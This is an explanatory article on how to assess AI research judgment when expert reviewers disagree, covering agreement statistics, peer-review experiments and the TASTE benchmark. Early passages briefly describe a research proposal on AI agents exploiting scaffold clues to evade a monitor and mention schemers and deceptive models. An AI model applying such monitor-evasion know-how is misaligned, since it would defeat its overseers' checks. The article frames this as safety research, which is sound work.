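# Measuring research judgment in AI when experts disagree

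## What research judgment is and how agreement among judges is measured

Research judgment, also called research taste, is the ability to assess research questions, proposals, arguments or findings before anyone has established their worth. Editors, funders and supervisors use it daily, and in 2025 and 2026 academics and AI developers began to test whether AI models have it. Such tests run into problems soonest in AI safety, the study of the risks of AI and how to reduce them, because experts there often disagree about which work is good and many of the questions have no answer key.

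Suppose an AI model must choose between two research proposals for a programme that can fund only one. The programme supports two researchers for four months, with $15,000 a month each for computing, which are the terms of a fellowship run by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The first proposal comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test of how well AI models judge safety proposals. It concerns AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, working inside a scaffold, software that in this case passes the agent's work to a second model for monitoring. An agent can pick up clues from the scaffold, such as delays or signs of which model is watching, and the researchers would measure whether those clues help it slip an attack past the monitor. The second proposal is hypothetical and based on another question from the same paper. It would investigate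 why defences against malicious instructions hidden in the material an AI reads score well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks in real use. If the model picks the first proposal, how would anyone know that it had chosen well?

### Judging research and carrying it out

Ranking proposals is one use of research judgment. Researchers also use it earlier, to choose a question, and later, to weigh arguments for and against a claim and to decide what a result implies and how far to trust it.

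Recent definitions of research judgment differ. Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *TastyBench*, wrote of the "intuitions and good judgment guiding a researcher's decisions", but set out to test the selection of experiments. For Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, taste covers what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, narrows it to judging, before the outcomes are known, which experiments are worth running. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes knowing which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. A model could be good at one of these skills and poor at another, so a score for "taste" means little unless the reader knows what the judges were shown.

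Carrying out research is a different skill from research judgment, and AI models have acquired it faster. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program run faster. In May 2025 its model achieved a threefold speed-up on average, and by April 2026 a successor reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. This task measures execution because the goal and the measure of success are fixed in advance.

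Anthropic has weaker evidence about judgment. It collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A Claude model that could see how the session ended then compared the AI's suggestion with the human's choice. It preferred the AI's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. Because Anthropic had picked moments where the human choice left room for improvement, the 64% does not mean that the model has better judgment than researchers in general.

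In practice, people still do the choosing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the work of its coding agents into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. By mid-August 2026, its research staff were using about three agent-workdays for every human workday, yet high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. But the two skills overlap. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) observe that tasks which look like pure execution contain many small judgment calls. An agent that tests another model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, what setting to build and how to interpret the results.

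### Why developers need an answer

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects that such a system could also do safety research. AI can already do some of this work when a benchmark can score the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including deception and sycophancy. They also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers for seven of the ten, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison was uneven because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

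Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because a benchmark can show whether a fix works, without relying on fallible human judgment. Much of safety research has no such benchmark. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree about what counts as success, from fuzzy tasks, where reasonable experts may differ. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as judging whether a photograph contains a bus. Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria for success, and human judgment on them is systematically flawed. One example Bowkis and colleagues give is deciding which research directions deserve resources.

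Researchers can make a model more capable by training it, measuring it, adjusting and trying again, but they cannot test whether a powerful model is safe by releasing it where it could do serious harm. Instead, they study substitutes, such as weaker models or staged scenarios, and judge how much these reveal about the powerful model. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, a set of tests for this sort of reasoning, conclude that people working to reduce AI risk often have to rely heavily on argument.

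### Questions that time, money or neither will settle

The scaffold proposal contains questions of three kinds, and what could serve as a standard differs for each.

Time can settle some questions about research judgment, such as whether other researchers will publish on the same problem within two years. Zhong and colleagues built their test on such questions. They froze the literature of four research areas at the end of 2025, had AI agents write more than 90,000 proposals from it, and compared these with the papers that people published between January and August 2026. On ideas, the agents' proposals matched the human papers at about 18% of the level at which the human papers matched one another. Researchers don't always pursue the work they should, so a proposal that nobody took up might be a missed opportunity. To check this, Zhong and colleagues asked experts to review a sample without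 knowing which texts were AI-written, and the experts rated the proposals with no human counterpart lowest.

An experiment can settle whether records of an agent's earlier sessions help it attack a test scaffold. The proposal estimates that the main engineering work will take about three weeks, after which the team will run the attacks and count the successes. However, running an experiment for every question soon becomes impractical. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) starts from the premise that running hundreds of experiments is infeasible, and trains models to predict which of two ideas will do better on a benchmark.

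In Kanke's study, six models proposed 415 experiments based on seven recent papers about language processing, and ranked their own proposals. Because the experiments were small, another AI agent could attempt all of them, including the lowest-ranked. The models' first choices matched the most valued experiment more often than a random pick would, but Kanke could not show that they did better than the experiment each model had written down first. The runs showed only whether a predicted result occurred, so three AI auditors still had to judge how valuable each experiment had been.

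Nobody can determine in time whether a more capable system with hidden aims would exploit the same clues in real use. This is an open safety question, meaning one about the risks of AI or how to reduce them that has no accepted answer and no practical test that would settle it now. One acknowledged limitation of the proposal is that its main test supplies the evidence in a batch, while a real schemer would gather it bit by bit. Some open safety questions are empirical, but their answers may arrive too late. Bowkis and colleagues warn that an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone catches the mistake.

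Other questions are what *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls conceptual. They have no realistically accessible true answer and no widely accepted method for reaching one, but people can make progress on them by debating arguments. One example is whether a given AI model is conscious. The question of whether a chemical causes cancer isn't conceptual, even if it is very hard to answer.

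It is useful to keep these kinds separate because evidence from one often has to stand in for evidence from another. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing AI models on completed research projects whose results postdate the models' training data, so that the examiner can check the models' answers against known outcomes. Success on these projects may not carry over to questions that remain open.

### Reliability and validity

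When time or money can settle a question, an examiner can eventually compare a verdict with ground truth, a correct answer known independently of the judges. For open questions, examiners usually rely on expert opinion instead. But Baig and colleagues point out that experts often disagree, which makes it unclear what the ground truth should be. In their study, pairs of safety researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time before any discussion, close to the 50% expected by chance.

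How much such disagreement matters depends on the distinction in measurement theory between reliability and validity. Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated, for instance with other judges. Validity is the degree to which it captures what its users want it to capture. Citation counts are highly reliable, because two people who look up a paper in the same database will get the same number, but their validity as a measure of good research is doubtful. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) cites earlier work on the sociology of science to argue that citations reflect authors' visibility and the venue's prestige more than quality.

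An invented example shows how much agreement among judges can differ from good judgment. Four proposals are up for funding, and a proposal deserves the money only if its problem is important and its approach is tractable, meaning that the team can make progress with it. Of the four judges, Ines considers only importance, Tomas considers only tractability, and Ruth and Pavel are swayed by polished writing.

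| Proposal | Important | Tractable | Polished | Worth funding | Ines | Tomas | Ruth | Pavel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | yes | fund | fund | reject | reject |
| B | yes | no | yes | no | fund | reject | fund | fund |
| C | no | yes | yes | no | reject | fund | fund | fund |
| D | no | no | no | no | reject | reject | reject | reject |

Ruth and Pavel agree every time but are right only about D. Ines and Tomas agree half the time, yet each is right about three proposals out of four, and a committee that funded only what both of them approved would make no mistakes. On an open safety question the "worth funding" column is missing, and an examiner who saw only the last four columns would think Ruth and Pavel were the better judges because they always agree.

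Real disagreements have different causes. Baig and colleagues attributed 21% of those in their study to researchers weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently, as Ines and Tomas do, and 17% to one researcher misreading the proposal. Discussion can correct a misreading, but it is less obvious that discussion should lead people with different, defensible priorities to agree.

### Measuring agreement

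The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. It is 100% for Ruth and Pavel and 50% for Ines and Tomas. But judges who guess also agree some of the time, and if they reject nearly everything, they agree most of the time. This matters for peer review. When NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent some submissions to two separate committees, both rejected most of them, so they were bound to agree often by chance.

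Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is calculated by multiplying the two judges' rates for each verdict and adding the products. Ines and Tomas each fund half the proposals, so their expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Their observed agreement is also 0.5, so their kappa is 0. Ruth and Pavel's kappa is 1. If two reviewers each reject 180 of 200 proposals and agree on 170, or 85%, their expected agreement is 0.82 and their kappa is 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17. If each had funded half, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70. When judges choose between two proposals and neither position is favoured, expected agreement is 0.5, so the 53% agreement among safety researchers corresponds to a kappa of 0.06.

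Kappa in this basic form treats scores of 4 and 5 as the same amount of disagreement as scores of 1 and 5. For numerical scores, researchers therefore tend to use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items rather than from differences between judges or noise. Some versions ignore it when one reviewer marks everything a point lower than the others, and some count it as disagreement, so researchers need to state which version they used. The coefficient also depends on which items are scored. Removing the weak proposals beforehand reduces the variation between items, which lowers the coefficient even though the judges are just as careful.

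Averaging several judges helps, because their individual errors partly cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the gain, where *r* is the reliability of one judge and *k* the number of judges:

reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If one judge has a reliability of 0.3, the average of two reaches 0.46, of four 0.63, and of ten 0.81.

The formula assumes that judges err independently. Adding ten more people with Ruth's weakness for good prose would make the average very stable but would not improve decisions. Bowkis and colleagues expect human reviewers to share errors because they share biases, and they expect the same of AI agents, which can also share weights and training data.

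Low reliability also limits how well scores can correlate with anything else, later success included. If the errors in two measures are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

The scores of a single reviewer with a reliability of 0.3 can thus have a correlation of at most √0.3, about 0.55, with an outcome, even if the outcome is measured perfectly. If the outcome measure has a reliability of only 0.5, the maximum falls to 0.39. A weak correlation between review scores and later success may therefore mean that reviewers lack foresight or that one of the two measures is noisy. A related limit applies when scoring an AI model against human labels. Some of the labels are wrong, so even a perfect judge would score below 100%. This maximum can be called the label ceiling.

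## How far human reviewers agree and what their scores predict

Experts have reviewed papers and grant applications for decades, and researchers have measured how often a second group of experts would reach the same verdict and whether the work that experts prefer turns out better. Both measurements matter to anyone who wants to hold an AI to the standard of expert reviewers, though little of the evidence comes from AI safety.

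### The same papers before two committees

In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the programme chairs of NeurIPS, sent about a tenth of the conference's 1,678 submissions to two committees that worked independently. They had divided the reviewers between the committees at random. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, gave the results for the 166 papers that completed both reviews:

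| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees agreed on 123 papers (74%) and split on 43. Committee 1 accepted 25.9% of the papers and committee 2 accepted 26.5%, so drawing lots at those rates would have produced agreement on 61.3%:

kappa = (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613) = 0.33

The committees split on 26% of the papers, not far from the 25% Cortes had forecast and the 20% Lawrence had forecast. But each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, which disturbed the field. That share is based on few papers, so Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a rerun would have kept anywhere between 38% and 64% of the accepted papers.

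By 2021 the conference was more than five times as large, and many researchers complained that reviewing had become noisier. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* by repeating the experiment with 882 papers. The two committees disagreed on 203 papers (23.0%), compared with 35.1% expected by chance, giving a kappa of about 0.35. A rerun would have replaced 50.6% of the accepted papers. Reviewing had not clearly improved or worsened since the first experiment.

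The committees had also marked which papers they would move up or down, so Beygelzimer and colleagues could work out what would have happened at other acceptance rates.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | Improvement on chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for talks | 3.1% | 88.8% | 8% |
| All except the weakest acceptances | 16.0% | 63.2% | 25% |
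| As actually decided | 22.7% | 50.6% | 35% |
| The strongest rejections as well | 34.4% | 42.7% | 35% |

When two committees accept papers at the same rate, the last column is kappa expressed as a percentage. Greater selectivity would thus make a conference's decisions more arbitrary, but accepting more papers would hardly make them less so. One committee chose 29 papers for talks and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Part of the decline in agreement is arithmetic, since two sets of imperfectly correlated scores always agree less about the top 3% than about the top quarter. The committees also chose talks partly for their appeal to a broad audience. But a fellowship programme that can take one proposal in thirty is about as selective, so the same arithmetic applies to it.

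Reviewers could also flag papers for ethical concerns, which is closer to the judgments that safety work requires. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, with three papers flagged by both.

### How much of a score belongs to the reviewer

To find out where the inconsistency came from, Cortes and Lawrence fitted a simple model to about 6,000 scores from 2014:

score = quality as reviewers in general see it + this reviewer's leniency + this reviewer's own view of this paper

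The variance in scores was 1.28 for opinions that a paper's reviewers shared, 0.24 for reviewer leniency, and 1.27 for opinions they did not share. Leniency therefore mattered little, and once Cortes and Lawrence had removed it, unshared opinions made up half the remaining variation. They call this half subjective. It covers anything peculiar to one reviewer and one paper, including a misreading or a rushed review as well as a considered preference.

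Cortes and Lawrence found support for the even split in the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores. But each average came from about three reviewers, and by the Spearman-Brown formula, single scores with a reliability of 0.5 should give averages that correlate at 0.75. Working backwards from 0.55 gives a reliability of only about 0.29 for a single reviewer, so individual scores may well be more than half subjective. The gap may have arisen because reviewers of the same paper discussed it, which could have drawn their scores together without bringing the two committees any closer. Cortes and Lawrence's own simulation also suggests less agreement than an even split would produce. With three reviewers and an even split, the committees should have agreed on about 63% of acceptances, but they agreed on 50%, although a gap of that size could also be chance.

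### Journals and grants

A reliability near 0.3 would be typical. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies of 19,443 manuscripts and found a mean kappa of 0.17 and a mean intraclass correlation of 0.34. These averages may be too high. Larger studies found less agreement, probably because small studies were published only when they found a lot of it. Giving larger studies more weight lowered the mean intraclass correlation to 0.23. Agreement did not differ detectably between disciplines, or by whether journals hid authors' names from reviewers.

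*Editorial Peer Reviewers' Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* (Kravitz, Franks and colleagues, 2010) reports a kappa of 0.11 for reviewers' agreement on whether to reject, across 2,264 manuscripts at the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*. Recommendations by the same reviewer on different manuscripts were more alike (0.23) than recommendations by different reviewers on the same manuscript (0.17). The editors still gave the recommendations weight, rejecting 88% of manuscripts that every reviewer wanted to reject and 20% of those that no reviewer wanted to reject.

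Some editors think kappa understates how far reviewers agree. Baethge, Franklin and Mertens (2013), in *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, stress that pairs of reviewers at their journal agreed 74.3% of the time on acceptance or rejection, which kappa did not reflect. But only 19% of the reviews there recommended rejection, so chance alone would produce agreement of about 69%. Authors may be glad that two reviewers usually agree, but the relevant figure for judging whether reviewers can tell manuscripts apart is the five points above chance.

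The largest recent study of grant review found similar figures. For *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and registered their predictions before the analysis. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging the three to five reviews an application typically received raised this to between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers for each application.

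The lowest agreement reported in the literature comes from a simulation of grant review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 real applications and found no agreement about their quality. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed. However, the test was hard because the reviewers had to separate good applications from excellent ones. All the applications had in fact been funded, either at once or after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*.

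Some studies report higher agreement. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* lists several single-reviewer reliabilities of about 0.2 but also one of 0.80. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, an analysis of a large European fellowship scheme, reports high agreement even between reviewers' independent assessments. But the proposals were generally strong and scored well, which left reviewers little room to differ.

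### What the scores predict

Reviewers who often disagree may still, on average, favour work that later proves valuable. Cortes and Lawrence checked this using citations seven years after the conference. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between average review scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. They traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, for which the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

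That conclusion may go too far because of range restriction: selecting items by their score leaves a group whose scores barely differ. Accepted papers all scored well, so their scores can explain little of the difference in their citations, while fashion, timing and luck vary as much as before. If *r* is the correlation across all submissions and *u* is the spread of scores in the selected group divided by the spread across all submissions, then

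correlation in the selected group = *r* × *u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²)

Suppose scores follow a bell curve, the conference accepts the top-scoring quarter, and scores and citations have a correlation of 0.30 across all submissions. The standard deviation of scores is then 0.49 times as large among accepted papers as among all submissions, and 0.73 times as large among rejected papers. These narrower ranges lower the correlation to 0.15 among accepted papers and 0.22 among rejected ones, even though reviewers judge both groups equally well.

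The second figure exactly matches what Cortes and Lawrence observed. The first is higher than their 0.05, but their estimate has a standard error of 0.05, so the difference is on the border of what chance could explain. Range restriction could therefore explain much, and perhaps all, of the contrast between accepted and rejected papers.

Among the same accepted papers, other ratings predicted citations better than the overall score did. Reviewers' answers on whether a paper might have a major impact had a correlation of 0.16 with citations. Their confidence in their own reviews had a correlation of 0.25, possibly because reviewers are surer about clearly written papers, which also attract more readers. These ratings had more room to vary because the conference had not selected papers mainly on them. Still, the overall score may be the least informative rating on the form for an examiner who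 wants to use it as the expert verdict.

Range restriction also affects agreement between reviewers. Hesselberg and colleagues studied four Norwegian funders. Reviewers at the Foundation Dam differed least, deviating from the average by 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, but reliability was also lowest there, at 0.18, because the applications received such similar scores. Reviewers at the Kavli Trust deviated by a full point, yet reliability was higher, at 0.26, because the scores were spread widely.

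### The dispute over NIH scores

Researchers who have studied NIH grants disagree on the same issue. In 2015 two economists analysed more than 130,000 NIH grants funded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents. They compared grants that the same panel had assessed in the same year, and controlled for each applicant's publications, earlier grants and institution. Reviewers therefore seemed to add information that was not in an applicant's CV.

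A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalysed the data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 percentiles, because the NIH now seldom funds grants with worse scores. Within this group, scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in productivity. In pairs of one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant had the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Grants in the top two percentiles earned more citations than the rest, but between the 3rd and the 20th percentile, scores were almost unrelated to citations. Among grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

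The two analyses hardly contradict each other. Citations vary so much between grants that a real difference in averages helps little in choosing between two particular applications. The restricted range is right for a funder that has already set the weak applications aside and needs to know whether reviewers can rank the rest. If the question is whether reviewers can judge research at all, dropping the weaker grants hides part of their skill. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers should pick the top fifth and that the agency should then choose among those by lottery or by its own priorities.

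*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* offers two explanations for the pattern. Panels may be able to recognise the top 2% and the weak applications, but not rank those in between. Or the signal at the top may come from fame, because well-known scientists attract both good scores and citations. The economists' controls make it less likely that fame explains the whole pattern, but can't rule that out. Both analyses covered only funded grants, so they can't show what the rejected applicants would have achieved.

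### Noise, values or knowledge

Reviewers may disagree because their judgments are noisy, because they value different things or because they know different things. Each cause needs a different remedy. Averaging scores from more reviewers reduces noise. When reviewers value different things, the average is only a compromise between their priorities, and it depends on who reviews. If one reviewer has found an error that the others missed, the average gives too little weight to the best-informed opinion.

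Noise clearly plays a large part in reviewers' disagreements. After the 2021 experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers who had handled the papers with split decisions why the decisions differed. In 48% of the responses, the paper had been a borderline case with no real disagreement. When they stopped counting adjacent borderline verdicts as disagreements, the disagreement rate fell from 23% to 16%. Hesselberg and colleagues found that most disagreement came from how particular reviewers judged particular applications. They calculated that removing every reviewer's general strictness or leniency would reduce disagreement by about 1.5%. Some of the remaining disagreement would vanish if the same person read the application again on another day, but only repeated reviews could show how much.

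Differences in values would persist. One possible source is the single overall score, since Cortes and Lawrence point out that reviewers may weight rigour, clarity, originality and significance differently. Reviewers may also see the same faults but mark them down by different amounts. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, quotes a member of Pier's team who was surprised that each reviewer was self-consistent but that reviewers differed in how they turned weaknesses into scores.

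Some researchers welcome disagreement among reviewers. Bornmann and colleagues cite the argument that very high agreement is a bad sign, because it suggests that an editor has chosen reviewers who think alike. Lawrence, in *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*, prefers inconsistent errors to consistent ones, because a good but unusual paper has a better chance when reviewers don't all make the same mistake.

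Reviewers also disagree on matters that have little to do with taste, so differences in values cannot explain all of their disagreement. In *Structured peer review*, a pilot at 23 Elsevier journals, reviewers answered specific questions about 107 manuscripts. Their agreement was 52% on whether the statistics were appropriate and well reported, and 53% on whether the data supported the conclusions.

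Reviewers could disagree because they know different things. At NeurIPS, the two committees disagreed on some papers because only one had noticed an incorrect proof, a flawed method or earlier work that was too similar. Hesselberg and colleagues found about 15% more disagreement in specialist reviews, though they had predicted less. Specialists may know more of the issues that informed people disagree on, or funders may send them the most complicated applications. Even co-authors, who know their papers thoroughly, disagreed on their relative worth roughly a third of the time when they ranked their joint submissions in 2021.

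Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured how discussion affects agreement among grant reviewers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers before discussion. Afterwards it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels. If discussion had mostly filled gaps in reviewers' knowledge of the applications, separate panels should have moved closer together. It seems more likely that each panel settled on its own view.

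### Whether reviewers at least screen out weak work

Defenders of peer review often say that reviewers can recognise bad work even though they can't rank good work, and agreement figures seem to support this. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best ones. At NeurIPS in 2021, a second committee would also have rejected 85% of the papers that the first rejected, but would have accepted only 49% of those that the first accepted.

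Much of this asymmetry comes from the low acceptance rate. A second committee that accepted 23% of papers at random would reject 77% of the papers the first committee rejected and accept 23% of those it accepted. In both cases, the real committees' agreement was about 34% of the way from chance to perfect. The NeurIPS figures are therefore no evidence that reviewers agree better about weak papers than about strong ones.

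Later outcomes support the defence better. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* (Jackson, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2011) followed submissions to the journal that Kravitz and colleagues had studied. Papers the journal published were later cited at 1.6 times the average rate for the group, compared with 1.1 times for rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. The journal's readership may explain some of this advantage. However, the economists who studied NIH grants found that scores were most informative among the best-rated grants, and saw no sign that reviewers had weeded out projects whose papers would attract few citations. They looked only at funded grants, so the worst applications had already been rejected.

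The evidence suggests that reviewers can distinguish between papers that are far apart in quality but struggle when the papers are close. This does not amount to a special talent for spotting weak work, and reviewers can still make serious errors. For example, the most cited paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 has more citations than all but two of the papers it accepted that year.

### Reviewers as a benchmark for AI

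An AI reviewer that matched 77% of the decisions of one NeurIPS committee from 2021 would do as well as the second human committee did, but so would a program that rejected every paper. The useful comparison is therefore between the AI's kappa and the second committee's, which was 0.35.

Labels for a new test will usually be noisier than the decisions of a whole committee. With two or three ratings per proposal and a single-reviewer reliability of 0.2 to 0.3, the average rating has a reliability of 0.33 to 0.56, which puts the label ceiling at a correlation of 0.58 to 0.75. An AI that reached this ceiling would agree with individual reviewers more than they agree with one another. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.3, the AI's scores would correlate with each of theirs at about 0.55. The AI could do this while having every bias the reviewers share, so exceeding human agreement does not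 by itself show better judgment.

The choice of proposals can also change the result greatly. An AI will look much more perceptive on a set that includes obviously weak proposals than on a shortlist without them. A safety funder mostly needs help with the shortlist, so a good score on the wider set would be poor evidence that the AI can provide that help. Any comparison between the AI and human reviewers should use the same proposals for both.

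If the experts reach their labels through discussion, the examiner also needs a second panel that has not heard the first panel's arguments. Agreement within the NIH panels reached an alpha of 0.67, and an examiner who had convened only one panel would have thought its labels were a sound standard.

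## The case for careful expert agreement as the standard

Reviewers of papers and grants often score without learning what their colleagues noticed in the same text. Some researchers therefore think expert judgment can still serve as a standard if examiners collect it more carefully.

Supporters of this standard argue that there is no alternative, since research programmes have no answer key and already rely on experienced researchers to decide what to pursue. They also argue that much of the disagreement among these researchers comes from errors that care can remove, such as misreading a proposal or not knowing that someone has already done the work. If two researchers discuss a proposal and correct such errors, and others who took no part in the discussion reach the same verdict, that verdict probably reflects something about the proposal and not only the researchers' tastes. A test needs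 only enough cases on which careful experts agree, and an AI that gets those cases wrong lacks something the experts have.

Baig and colleagues built their benchmark, TASTE, on this view. They also argue that a model able to predict experts' judgments well could replace some of the feedback researchers give one another. That would be useful even where nobody can show that the experts are right.

### Delphi and IDEA

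Fixed procedures for improving expert judgment are much older than AI models. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described a method they had developed at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Experts answer a series of questionnaires and receive a summary of the group's answers between rounds. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four rounds, in which anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half of the group's answers may defend it or change it. Answers are anonymous, and the group's verdict is a statistic such as the median, so nobody has to give way to the most senior or most talkative member.

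Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, tested the procedure on students, who estimated facts they didn't know, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. After they saw the group's answers, their estimates converged, and the median moved towards the truth more often than away from it. In another experiment, two groups of five students alternated between face-to-face discussion and questionnaires, and the questionnaires produced the more accurate answer to 13 of 20 questions. Chance could explain that result, but other experiments had similar results, and Dalkey concluded that discussion usually makes a group's estimates worse.

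The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) brings discussion back under tighter rules. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe how experts first research a question and give a private estimate. The experts then compare answers with a facilitator's help and give a second private estimate, and an analyst averages the results. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and the experts need not reach a consensus.

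In one exercise, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one answered 0.5 or less, but the remaining estimate pulled the average up to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14. Taking the median would have removed the outlier's effect without any discussion, but the group would not have learned why someone had given that estimate. A later case study, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018), found that pooled estimates almost always beat individual ones and that the discussion round improved them further.

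These successes all concern questions with correct answers. Hemming and colleagues restrict structured protocols to scientific questions, excluding value judgments, and warn that even a good protocol does not guarantee accuracy. Choosing between two research proposals involves both a forecast of what the experiments will show and a value judgment about what matters. Dalkey thought Delphi might still work for value judgments, and proposed checking whether two similar groups reach similar verdicts, as they usually should if there is anything to be right about. If most verdicts fail this test, he wrote, they probably have little substance.

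### How TASTE collected its judgments

Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellows. They had a model, Claude Opus 4.6, work backwards from each proposal to a question that could have prompted it. They discarded questions that were vague or gave away the original idea and added some of their own, for a total of 45. The model wrote 80 proposals for each question. AI graders narrowed these down, and an AI agent under human supervision picked three per question, favouring variety and a resemblance to the human proposals. The model then condensed each of the 135 proposals to 200 to 250 words.

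Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, rated the proposals. Four of them took each question and worked in three steps:

1. Each researcher scored the three proposals alone, from 1 to 5. A score of 1 stood for the typical output of an AI model, 3 for the level of a research fellow and 5 for that of a full-time safety researcher. Researchers also rated their confidence in these scores as weak, medium or strong. They had 90 minutes for every five questions.
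2. The four split into two pairs, and each pair spent 60 minutes per five questions talking through its disagreements.
3. Each researcher revised their own scores and confidence. Partners did not have to agree.

Because the two pairs worked separately, Baig and colleagues could check one pair's verdicts against the other's. This check matters because discussion in the NIH simulation produced agreement within panels but none between them.

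Each item in the benchmark is a pair of proposals with a label marking one as better. The label comes from a single researcher, the anchor. A pair could be included only if the anchor was strongly confident about both proposals after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart, a large gap given that 72% of all scores were either 2 or 3. A third filter limited each proposal to ten pairs. Without it, one proposal would have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs that passed the first two filters. The final benchmark has 92 pairs covering 50 proposals. The two proposals answer the same question in 18 of the pairs and different questions in the other 74.

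### What discussion did to agreement

The headline result is that agreement with the researchers in the other pair rose from 53% to 68%. The first figure covers all preferences before discussion, and the second only the strongly confident ones after it. The full results for proposals that answer the same question show how much depends on confidence:

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
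|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not increase agreement among the researchers overall. Agreement improved only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence afterwards, which made up about a fifth of the total. This may be partly because a researcher who still felt sure after hearing a colleague's objections was more likely to have a reason that others would accept.

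Confidence alone would have been a weak filter. Dalkey's students who rated themselves as more competent were no more accurate than their whole group, although groups did better on questions where their average confidence was higher. Strong confidence also meant little in TASTE before the discussion.

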